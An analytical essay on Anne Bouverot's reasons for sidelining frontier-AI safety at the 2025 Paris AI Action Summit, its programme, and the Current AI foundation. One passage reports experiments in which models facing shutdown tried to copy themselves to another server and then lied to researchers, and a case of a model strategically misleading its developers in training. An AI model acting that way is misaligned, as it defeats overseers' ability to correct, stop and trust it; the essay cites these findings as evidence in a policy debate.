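# Anne Bouverot's defence of the Paris AI Action Summit's turn from safety

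## Anne Bouverot and the summit she was asked to organise

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain had started fifteen months earlier to deal with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, prepared the Paris meeting. Under her, safety became one of five themes, and most of the programme dealt with jobs, culture, the environment, wider access to AI and its use in the public interest. People who had found the earlier talk of catastrophe overheated welcomed the change. Many researchers who worry about severe risks did not, because AI systems were improving fast and the summits were the main occasion on which heads of government and heads of AI companies discussed those risks together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author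 of the field's standard textbook, said that people concerned about safety saw a downgrade.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. It invited ministers and officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, along with the European Union, researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies. The narrow agenda covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the severe harm such models might do. Someone might use one to help make a weapon of mass destruction, or a system might act against human intentions while people were unable to correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control.

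Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future, underlay both worries. It overlaps with loss of control but is not the same. A system that nobody can stop could do great damage that humanity survives and recovers from, and a person can take loss of control seriously while thinking extinction very unlikely. Public argument about the summits has often treated the two as one.

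In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they should work together to understand it. The declaration is not binding, but it was new for the United States and China to sign the same statement on the subject. The practical results came from separate announcements at the summit. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body with the technical staff to test models. A few companies promised governments priority access to their models for testing before release. The participants also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, to lead a review of the evidence. The review became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition was published in January 2025, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

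South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024, with the leaders meeting by video. Its main result was the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia voluntarily promised to identify, assess and manage severe risks from their frontier models. Each company was to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to publish these plans by the next summit, in Paris.

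The value of these commitments is open to doubt. Every company set its own thresholds, and none faced a penalty for missing them. "Commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words," said Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. He also wanted more Chinese signatories, as Zhipu was the only one. Bengio thought the two summits had moved things in the right direction but fallen well short of what was needed. The agenda had also begun to widen before Paris. At Seoul, governments put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in their declaration, though the result people remember from that summit concerned safety.

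### From a doctorate in AI to diplomacy

Bouverot took a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure in Paris in the early 1990s, then left the field because she did not expect it to affect society any time soon. "This is how much of a crystal ball I had," she joked in December 2024. She went into telecommunications, worked for the French operator Orange, and in the early 2010s became director general of the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, which promotes common standards so that their networks work together. Bouverot has said that the job was also diplomacy. It is probably the part of her career that best explains the summit she built, because running such a body means getting rival companies and many governments to agree on something modest and usable.

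From there she moved to Morpho, a French maker of facial recognition and other biometric systems, which she led until its acquisition in 2017. She later co-founded the Fondation Abeona, a non-profit that promotes "responsible AI". By the time Macron's office called, she had experience with AI research, biometric products and AI ethics, but she had not worked on frontier safety, the effort to find and prevent severe harm from the most capable models.

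The call came early in 2024, while she was finishing a report on national AI policy. The post of special envoy was unpaid.

### What the French AI Commission wrote about fear

The French AI Commission, which the government had set up in September 2023 with Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion as co-chairs, wrote the report. Fifteen experts held hearings with some 600 people, collected about 7,000 answers to an online consultation, and delivered their conclusions to Macron in March 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is mainly an investment plan, with 25 recommendations costing about €5 billion a year for five years. The commission worried most that France and Europe would fall behind, but it also addressed existential risk directly in the first chapter, "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it".

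The commissioners said that people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it, and that today's AI would not lead to the end of humanity. They compared present fears with fears about earlier inventions. Some of those had been imaginary, such as the belief that the speed of trains would blind passengers. Others had been real, since railways did have serious accidents and the authorities had to respond. The commissioners also cited a survey in which 68 per cent of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development.

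They then sorted the risks into three groups: imperfection (false or biased output), malicious use, and systemic risks to society. On malicious use, they cited a RAND Corporation study to say that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. This judgement covered the models of the time, and they did not say how long it would hold. Under systemic risks, they wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence. Such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. They still called for vigilance, and said France therefore needed the means to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it could anticipate new risks.

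The Commission's denial of existential risk concerns today's systems, so French safety advocates' complaint that it dismissed the risk is too strong if taken literally. The passage on systemic risks leaves open the question of future systems, and the commissioners drew a practical conclusion from it. Later in the same chapter, they said they expected machines to overtake humans in a growning number of areas, gradually and on an uncertain timetable.

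The complaint has more force against what the French Artificial Intelligence Commission did with the concession. People who warn of extinction are mostly talking about systems that do not exist yet, so saying that present ones are harmless does not answer them. In that later passage, on AI that is smarter than humans, the commissioners described a dystopian future of information bubbles, displaced workers and concentrated power, but did not ask whether anyone could control such machines. Their details on the capacity for evaluation covered reliability, bias, conformity with European law and common standards, with very little on how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. They also argued against having one authority enforce the EU's AI law, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", because every sector's regulator would need to learn about AI. They allotted 1 per cent of their proposed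 spending to French, European and global governance combined.

The commissioners also cited the wrong document. They described the spring 2023 statement whose signatories urged governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But their footnote leads to the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training of the largest models for six months. The commissioners did not engage with either argument.

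Bouverot took the same approach when she and her co-chair Aghion presented the report to the French parliament's office for the assessment of science and technology on 26 March 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). She spoke of a "reasoned optimism" and of risks, particularly societal and environmental ones. France had noticed the dangers of social networks late, she said, and should not be late again. When a senator asked about deepfakes, she talked about watermarks and punishing fraud. Nobody at the hearing brought up existential risk. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chaired the office, had opened the hearing by already hoping for less science fiction about AI and more action.

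The Commission also wanted the French summit to found a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It proposed an international fund for public-interest AI of about €500 million a year, similar to Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris. Beyond global governance, the commissioners listed four areas for progress at the summit: AI for the common good, innovation and an open ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. The Paris programme followed this outline closely. However, the summit Bouverot prepared did not create a World AI Organization, so it did less on binding rules than the commission she co-chaired had proposed.

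### How the Paris programme was built

Bouverot's team organised the work in five tracks. The law firm Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* gives the aims of each, which come to roughly this:

- **Public-interest AI:** to build open public infrastructure for AI that brings social, economic and environmental benefits.
- **Future of work:** to discuss how AI can raise both productivity and well-being.
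- **Innovation and culture:** to support innovation that works with all sectors of the economy, the creative industries above all.
- **Trust in AI:** to strengthen the mechanisms that create trust, on the basis of a scientific consensus about safety and security.
- **Global AI governance:** to shape an effective and inclusive international framework.

Each track had a working group. In her introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot writes that the groups involved more than 700 people and that the organisers also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. India co-chaired the summit, sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and jointly led the group on governance.

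The Paris summit was much larger than Bletchley. The organisers expected almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of companies and civil society. The final declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), puts the number at over 100 countries. That figure covers companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments, so it isn't directly comparable with Bletchley's 28. Even so, many more parts of the world were represented, which was an achievement for a summit that emphasised inclusion.

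The French planned a week of AI events, from 6 to 11 February, around the summit's two official days. Bouverot described the programme to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). It included about a hundred events, among them scientific days at Saclay, a cultural programme at the national library and the Conciergerie, and a business day at Station F, the large Paris start-up campus. More people wanted to come than the Grand Palais, the main venue, could hold.

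Safety remained on the programme as part of the "trust in AI" track, and Macron's editorial for the press kit listed trusted AI, following on from Bletchley Park and Seoul, as his first priority. But safety had only a small place. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three major objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive governance. Safety appears there only as an adjective in the first objective. Bouverot's own two-page introduction to the press kit does not use the words "safety" or "risk".

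The format had a similar effect. At Bletchley, ministers discussed severe risks because little else was on the agenda. In Paris, sessions on different themes ran in parallel, so a delegate who went to hear about jobs or culture could miss the safety discussion, which continued the work of the first two summits. Broad attendance at the summit therefore did not mean that the safety sessions were broadly attended.

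At the hearing on 5 February, five days before the summit opened, Bouverot talked about open-source models, training, energy and the wish to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, was the only speaker to mention existential risk, and he did so in passing, to describe what he called the alarmist school. The summit's agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

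## Her reasons for moving safety from the centre

Bouverot explained this change mainly in two interviews. She gave the first on 19 July 2024 to Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and AI specialists that publishes a podcast. The second appeared in early February 2025, days before the summit. Her best argument is about voluntary pledges, and safety advocates partly agree with it. Her weakest is about loss of control, and the rest depend on it, because most of what she said about tone and audience would matter much less if that danger were real and close.

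### Fear and the front foot

Haddad asked why France had changed the name from Safety Summit to Action Summit. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". She added that, after two summits, governments also had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". In *From Safety To Action*, the policy analyst Hugo Neuillé (2025) presents this as her direct answer to safety researchers worried by the new name, but she had said it more than six months earlier, to a friendly interviewer.

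She gave a softer account when Haddad interviewed her again in December 2024. In extracts from White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview “Global Ecosystem of AI Coming Together”* (2024), she says the summit's name reflects both the risks and the opportunities of AI. "We want to mitigate the risks," she said, and also to "lean into the opportunities".

Both versions assume that people fear AI because they do not understand it. Bouverot likes to quote Marie Curie: "Nothing in life is to be feared, it is only to be understood." On 5 February 2025, she similarly told deputies that training and experiment would reduce people's fears. This is sensible advice for an office worker nervous about a chatbot, but Curie is an awkward authority on dangerous technology because she died at 66 of a blood disorder that radiation had probably caused.

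Bouverot gave Haddad no example of talk about safety holding anyone back. The Bletchley summit, the one most concerned with danger, had led two governments to set up testing institutes, which looks like action. Her critics also did not ask her to choose between safety and wider access. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested combining the two by having countries that received help with AI promise in return to follow good safety practice. Yoshua Bengio said he embraced the French organisers' concern for poorer countries "completely".

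Stuart Russell suspected another motive. The downgrading of safety looked to him like a signal that France wanted to "charge ahead" and would not put obligations on companies. Bouverot's own writing partly supports his suspicion. In *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (2025), an article from around the time of the summit, she warned Europe against impeding AI "through excessive caution" and called for simpler regulation.

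### Pledges, standards and the Seoul deadline

Bouverot praised the first two summits for bringing people together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but she did not want "any further voluntary commitments" from Paris. Haddad put it to her that "voluntary" basically means nobody is checking, and she agreed. As one would expect from a former head of the GSMA, she wanted to move to standards, with each company publishing how it performed against them, because otherwise people could only trust the companies or go without the information. A common standard would also let outsiders compare companies' results.

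Anderljung made the same complaint when he warned about commitments without follow-up, but he and Bouverot differed over the remedy. He wanted stronger ways to hold companies to the promises they had already made.

By February 2025 her plan had become more modest. "There's already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies," she said, and the organisers now meant to make these compatible with each other and with existing regulation. That might save companies some paperwork, but it would not show whether they had met their commitments.

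The Paris summit was the obvious place to check whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then, and Bouverot had told Haddad that "we should take stock of what has been agreed". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the programme included no follow-up from those companies. They want stricter management of frontier risks, so they are not neutral. The omission also doesn't show that the companies broke their promise, since a company can publish a framework without a summit session about it. But if Campos and Touzet are right, Bouverot did not do the checking that her own argument called for. I would count this against her more heavily than any of her critics' objections to the argument itself.

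France took one practical step on 3 February when, as Neuillé notes, it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute. But a body announced a week before the summit could hardly have reviewed sixteen companies' plans in time.

Bouverot also proposed to publish only some test results. She told the Washington AI Network that results on privacy, speed or ability in a given language "absolutely should be open", while each country would want to keep its national security tests to itself. The distinction is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. But tests for help with weapons are among those that matter most for the Seoul commitments, so under her scheme the public might not have learned whether a model had crossed its maker's own limit for severe risk.

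### What red-teaming means to citizens

Bouverot doubted that a summit should spend its time on frontier models or on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" she asked Haddad. She would rather talk about how AI could help detect cancer, change education or deal with climate change.

Bouverot had a fair point about legitimacy. Haddad had complained that testing seemed to happen in a closed room among an elite, and she answered that this feeling was even stronger in countries without a testing institute. A meeting of some hundred countries has to make sense to those countries too. She then tried to explain testing in plain words, saying that testers ask a model a set of questions and check that the answers make sense. She compared this with medicine, where doctors do not always understand how a drug works but test whether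 it does what they want.

That describes a test of ordinary reliability. A model could pass it and still help a determined user do serious harm, which is why red-teamers look for failures that ordinary questions would not reveal. The comparison with medicine also helps her critics, because in most countries a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug. People can also want protection without understanding the method, as most airline passengers want safe aircraft without knowing how engineers certify them. In the survey that her own commission cited, a majority supported a pause, which makes it hard to argue that the public had no interest in the subject.

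Bouverot and Haddad were speaking on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers and flights around the world. Discussing the failure, Bouverot said that chatbots such as ChatGPT were not critical systems, because losing access to one was "annoying" but would not delay a flight. She argued that regulators should therefore look at particular uses, such as those in aviation, and apply the kind of procedures those industries already have.

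This works well when a known industry puts AI to a known use, but less well when somebody misuses a general-purpose model or the model takes actions nobody asked for, because no industry regulator is responsible for either. By February 2025 the leading companies were turning towards agents, systems that operate a computer and carry out tasks on their own. The effects of a chatbot going offline are a poor guide to what an agent might do while it is running.

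### "No evidence of that risk today"

In her February interview, Bouverot defended leaving loss of control off the Paris agenda, saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She wanted policy to work "from the level of scientific consensus", whatever that was.

Russell thought the evidence was new, and said that things people had been writing about for ten years "are happening now". In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, placed several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried and failed to copy themselves to a new server. When researchers asked why, the models sometimes gave false answers and often stuck to them under further questioning. In the same month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically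 misled its developers during training.

Researchers built the situations in these experiments, one of them openly fictional, and no model escaped. The experiments do not show how often a model in ordinary use would behave like this, or whether it could succeed. If Bouverot meant that no AI system had yet escaped human control, her statement is true. But she said there was no evidence of the *risk*, and a risk concerns what may happen later. Attempts at self-copying and deception are evidence about that, even when they fail. Only the broader claim, that there is no evidence of the risk, would justify leaving the subject off the agenda.

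Her appeal to consensus has a similar problem. Bengio acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Because the harm could be so severe, he argued, governments should apply the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive measures before scientists agree. UN declarations on the environment invoke the principle, and people have also applied it to human cloning.

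The principle does not specify how unlikely a disaster must be before a government can stop worrying about it, or how much to spend on prevention, and someone could use it to block almost any new technology. Still, Bengio was asking for much less than a ban, and putting loss of control on the agenda of a two-day summit would have required very little.

The French deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq raised a related point before the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale record of 5 February, he recalled that an ethics commission had curbed cloning and asked whether AI had a similar body that could limit its use, particularly in weapons. Benoît Tabaka of Google France replied by mentioning the national ethics committee and Google's own restraint, and Bouverot did not add anything.

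Bouverot was willing to act on forecasts about other subjects. Milmo (2025), in *‘Engine of inequality’*, reports that she opened the summit by warning that AI's "current trajectory is unsustainable" for the environment. She also cited a projection that AI's energy use could grow tenfold by 2026. Her defenders could answer that people can measure electricity use and extrapolate from it, whereas there are no past cases of lost control to extrapolate from. That difference justifies less confidence about loss of control, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk out.

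Later evidence has made her position harder to hold. The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes it as the work of over 100 experts across 30 countries on what frontier systems can do, the risks they pose and the available safeguards. A review on this scale makes it difficult to treat severe risk as a passing fashion of 2023. It does not establish that loss of control is likely, because it summarises existing research and adds no new experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Because of those cases, the worry no longer rests only on fictional scenarios, but they fall well short of a system that people can no longer correct or stop.

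### Had the debate moved on?

Bouverot also presented herself as following a change that had already happened. She said the Bletchley summit came at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and that the conversation had since turned to AI's tangible effects. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," she said, though she was "quite happy" with it.

She had support from researchers who study the harm AI already does. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended Bletchley, called the summit's focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said this concern had "drowned out" others, and talk of existential harm did not translate into specific things policymakers could do now. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, had made a similar point in London on Bletchley's opening day,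 when she asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

But these critics wanted governments to deal with different harms, such as biased algorithms and disinformation. That doesn't mean they wanted a summit about opportunities. When Haddad asked how much time Bouverot spent worrying about bias, she talked about the shortage of women in AI and her hope for gender-balanced photographs from Paris. At the parliamentary hearing, the deputy Sabrina Sebaihi asked about facial recognition and wrongful arrests of people of African descent. Bouverot, who had once run a facial recognition company, did not reply, but the foreign ministry adviser Julien Nocetti said that the summit and its side events would discuss discrimination.

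Bengio said that business people did sense that the conversation had left these risks behind, but that recent results had made scientists more concerned. Not everyone in business had lost interest. Milmo reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, said in Paris on the eve of the summit that systems matching human intelligence were "perhaps five years away" and carried "inherent risk", although he expected people to manage it. If Bouverot meant to follow the science, a change of mood among executives and ministers should not have counted for much.

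In the December podcast she said that countries and companies were in competition and would remain so, and that the summit should concentrate on what they could still agree on. I think this is a better argument for demoting safety, though she did not offer it as one. On this view, rivals can discuss public datasets and energy use more easily than limits on their best models. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which counts against the argument, but that was in 2023, under a different American president.

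### The "science fiction" remark

Bouverot told the opening ceremony on 10 February that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". The quotation comes from *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in China Daily. Fortune and other outlets reported a dismissal of existential risk.

The sentence does not mention extinction or loss of control. Bouverot had also used the phrase "science fiction" twice at the hearing five days earlier, both times more mildly. She told a deputy who had asked about investment and cybersecurity that the more people understood and tried AI, the more they saw that it was a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, and not science fiction. Later, when asked about pupils who use ChatGPT, she welcomed that discussion had moved from science fiction to concrete cases. In both answers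 she was contrasting AI as people imagine it with AI as they use it, and neither answer was about existential risk.

Her February interview is harder to read charitably. In it she said that at the time of the Bletchley summit "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". That summit was about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and in the same interview she said there was no evidence of loss of control. The staging in Paris suggested a similar view. RUSI describes banners in the main hall promoting "Science, not Science Fiction".

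Her words only partly support what the press reported. She dismissed severe risk from frontier AI as a subject for this summit, in a phrase that made people who worried about it sound unserious, and reporters could reasonably hear contempt in it. But she did not say that such a risk could never arise, so saying flatly that she denied existential risk overstates her remarks.

Bouverot's article lists "a loss of control" first among the concerns that AI raises, but I doubt this helps her defenders much. She doesn't attribute the concern to anyone in particular or return to it. The next paragraph is about people who do not want "a handful of tech giants" to lead the revolution, so she may well have meant societies losing control of the technology to companies. If she meant AI systems escaping human control, she doesn't respond to that concern in the article.

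The French state had been willing to discuss the subject more seriously. Neuillé notes that in May 2024 France and China issued a joint declaration that addressed AI safety and existential risks.

### What she has said since

In an October 2025 Q&A with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Bouverot said people had once thought social media harmless but now saw its effects on self-esteem and suicide among young people. She said AI was "in its infancy", but children and teenagers were already using it heavily, so "now is the time when we need to act". France planned to put the subject on the agenda when it hosted the G7 in 2026.

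This is close to the reasoning she had resisted from Bengio. She wanted governments to act before the full harm was known, because waiting had gone badly with social media. She had more evidence here, since there was that precedent and children were already using AI, but she no longer seemed to require a settled consensus first. When the interviewer asked about the upside and risks of AI in coming years, she named the challenges of getting people to adopt it quickly and making sure that countries could develop their own. She did not mention misuse for weapons or loss of control.

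She kept to the same themes at the next summit, in Delhi. In her keynote of 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she discussed health, data sharing, research, AI for the common good and energy before turning to safety, "especially for children". She called for stronger age checks and a fight against cyberbullying. She did not mention loss of control, though the second International AI Safety Report had come out seventeen days earlier. Her public statements since Paris therefore show more concern about present harm to children, but no sign that she has changed her mind about severe risk from frontier AI.

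Macron's office has moved further. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, cites the Seoul commitments and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, backed by shared technical standards. It also calls for quick results on incident reporting and verification. Bouverot had argued for standards in July 2024, in the same conversation where she asked what frontier models meant to citizens. But the Call is a policy statement and does not show whether she now sees the danger differently.

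## What she offered instead: public-interest AI and the Current AI foundation

Bouverot wanted the summit to address the concentration of AI development. A few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI, and everybody else buys it from them. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 5 February 2025, the deputy Alain David cited a Stanford count of 61 major models from the United States, 21 from Europe and 15 from China. Bouverot told the deputies that France and Europe should find a "third way", different from the American and Chinese approaches. She also wanted regions outside the leading countries to develop AI of their own.

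Buying a finished product does not always meet the need. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant to look it up, but today's AI barely works in her language. A company that earns most of its money from English speakers has little reason to fix that, and the farmer's government can't fix it without data, engineers and a model it is allowed to change.

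### From shared data to working tools

Public-interest AI means data, tools and models that serve public needs and that people outside the leading companies and countries can use. Bouverot's plan began with data, because models learn about a language or a disease from examples, and nobody has collected enough of them for many languages. Open-source tools came next, so that local developers could adapt existing software without asking permission.

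Bouverot preferred small models built for particular uses. At the hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that a company developing its own models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely for computing power. A small model costs much less and uses less electricity. Bouverot pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model had just startled investors, as proof that newcomers could compete through open source, although she disliked its slanted answers on some political questions. The plan also included training people to build and run these systems and giving them access to computers.

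Her best example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the shape a chain folds into largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Biologists had been depositing their results since 1971 in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held well over 100,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it. The model learned from those examples to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. "We need to enable more databases like this," Bouverot said.

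The example supports her because the data were harder to replace than the model. Within a year of AlphaFold's breakthrough in 2020, a university group in Seattle published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. Both programs were trained on the same archive, and nobody could have repeated the fifty years of experiments behind it in that time.

It is less helpful as an argument about concentration, since the group that made the most of this public archive belonged to Google. A public dataset of Wolof speech would be open to Google too, and Google could do more with it than a start-up in Dakar. Wolof speakers might still be much better off. Protein structures are also unusually easy to share because they don't raise problems of patient privacy or publishers' copyright, unlike the healthcare and media datasets the foundation wanted to open up.

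France had already tried to build a public model. The deputy Sophia Chikirou asked what had become of Bloom, an open model to which about a thousand researchers had contributed with support from the national research centre CNRS. Bouverot answered that it still existed and that researchers could download it from Hugging Face. Chikirou said she had checked the day before and it no longer existed. Bouverot was right about the download, but the exchange shows that a public model may matter little once it falls behind. Bouverot said that applications in health or industry would make more of a difference than the models themselves.

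### Who was to pay for Current AI

The partners launched Current AI on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day. The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes it as a $400 million investment and names Martin Tisné as its founder. Current AI was to work on wider access to valuable datasets, open standards and tools, and ways to audit AI systems and hold their makers to account. Macron promised that it would also give partners computing power, which is more expensive than any of these.

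Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said that governments would provide half the foundation's money, industry a quarter and philanthropy a quarter. The target is $2.5 billion over five years. The launch announcement doesn't give this sum, but Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the parliamentary hearing, attributed a figure of €2.5 billion to Bouverot, and she described the foundation without confirming or correcting it. Over five years, €2.5 billion equals the €500 million a year that her commission proposed in 2024. Applied to the dollar target, her formula works out as follows.

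| Source | Share | Of the $400 million at launch | Of the $2.5 billion target | Per year for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 50% | $200 million | $1.25 billion | $250 million |
| Industry | 25% | $100 million | $625 million | $125 million |
| Philanthropy | 25% | $100 million | $625 million | $125 million |

France contributed €100 million, slightly more than $100 million at the time. For public money to make up half of the launch funding, as Bouverot had planned, other governments would have had to contribute almost as much again. Eight signed up as partners: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The MacArthur Foundation credits "other leading governments" with part of the investment but gives no amounts, and these eight may have offered mainly political support. If only France paid, the public share was about a quarter.

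The list of seven "core partners" suggests that philanthropy contributed more than its share. Four are philanthropic: the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations and AI Collaborative, which Fortune (2025) identifies as an initiative of the Omidyar Network. Two are companies, Google and Salesforce, and France is the only government. But the list does not show how much each partner gave, and no breakdown by type of funder appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the funding followed the formula.

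At the full target, France's contribution would cover about 8 per cent of the governments' share. Other states would have to provide the rest, and they have announced little so far. The United States and China were not partners at launch, and neither was India, which co-chaired the summit.

### What Current AI has done since

The foundation was slow to start. It began under an interim committee and was still advertising for its first chief executive in July 2025, five months after the launch (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, according to Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*. She had founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for children, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

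In July 2026 Stanciuc wrote that Current AI had "just started spending". Its commitments were still a little over $400 million, the same as seventeen months earlier. Steady progress towards $2.5 billion would have put them at about $700 million by then. These commitments are only pledges, and there seem to be no published totals for money received or spent.

In the podcast interview that Graham wrote up, Bdeir told the host, Hala Hanna, that her organisation was "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once", which made it complicated to run. She divides its work into giving grants, building technology with partners and connecting the people involved. One grant programme supports the use of AI to preserve cultures. She says it began when she tried to use an image generator to make a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. The picture showed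 orange hummus, small plates with hardly any food, and no water. These errors are small, but they illustrate what happens when a model learns about a region mostly from outsiders' pictures of it.

Its most visible product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI and open-source contributors built it in seven weeks, as the first step in a twelve-month project called AI Potluck. The chatbot does not pose as a person or try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, look at the tools running in the background, and delete all their data with one click. By the end of October 2026 the project had moved on to a second version, introduced with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*.

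Seven weeks is fast, and it supports Bouverot's view that open components let newcomers build useful things cheaply. But Current AI did not have to make the most expensive component, the model. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre had already developed. EPFL, one of those universities, gives no figures for how many people use the chatbot or how well it performs compared with commercial ones.

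Another project comes closer to addressing the farmer's problem. Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, built a device that handles Indian languages without an internet connection. A manager at Bhashini told Rest of World that the device lost no accuracy despite its limited hardware, but Bhashini helped build it and so isn't an independent source. The partners planned to publish the designs so that others could copy it. The device was a first demonstration, so it's too early to know whether farmers will use it.

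Two prototypes and a grant programme are a respectable start for an organisation that has had a chief executive for less than a year. But they are far from the public alternative to the leading companies' AI that Bdeir says she is building.

### The coalition and the €109 billion

Bouverot's second initiative was the Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose early supporters included Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face. Its members were to agree on common ways to measure AI's environmental impact, set up an observatory to track it, and encourage efficient hardware and software through rankings and perhaps research prizes. Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at Hugging Face, hoped it would bring more transparency. Companies often don't disclose how long they trained a model, and data-centre operators don't publish how much energy their chips use, so "nobody has all of the numbers".

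Common measurements would be useful, but the coalition is informal and set no targets for cutting energy or water use. A company could join, report its consumption accurately and keep increasing it.

Current AI's members had plenty of reason to increase its funding. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private money for data centres. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 to €50 billion and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield for €20 billion. The total was about 280 times what Current AI had at launch. The two sums differ in kind, because data centres are expensive and their investors expect a return, while Current AI's backers do not. Even so, the gap suggests that the investment was likely to change more than Current AI would.

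Andrea Miotti runs Control AI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI. He had said before the summit that it looked to him like "a French industry fair", and he thought the organisers were turning a meeting about safety into one about innovation. The business day at Station F supported his view, as did the fact that the French government and Mistral, the country's leading AI company, had both lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act.

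Bouverot hardly disputed the economic part of the charge. She told the deputies that the summit had "a clear economic objective" and was a chance to promote French companies and their products. She presented France's low-carbon electricity as an advantage for training models there, so her environmental argument also supported French data centres. Host countries normally want to benefit their own industry. To answer Miotti, she would have to argue that the summit did other things as well, and Current AI is the best evidence for that.

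The foundation did, however, have some ties to industrial policy. In his statement for the launch, Macron said it would help in "developing our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the open letter supporting it. According to the OECD, European partners in a French programme that takes AI projects from feasibility studies to the market may be able to get money from Current AI. None of this is improper, but a Kenyan or Chilean official might wonder how much of the fund would go to Europe.

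### Corporate power

Groups that care about openness and inclusion were mostly pleased. Mozilla, which had argued for public AI for some time and was now seeing its ideas adopted, called the summit a milestone for open and public AI. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and campaigners, also welcomed the broader agenda.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that the summit left corporate power untouched. So did Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies bias in AI. Their criticism is more awkward for Bouverot than Miotti's because they accept her description of the problem but reject her remedy.

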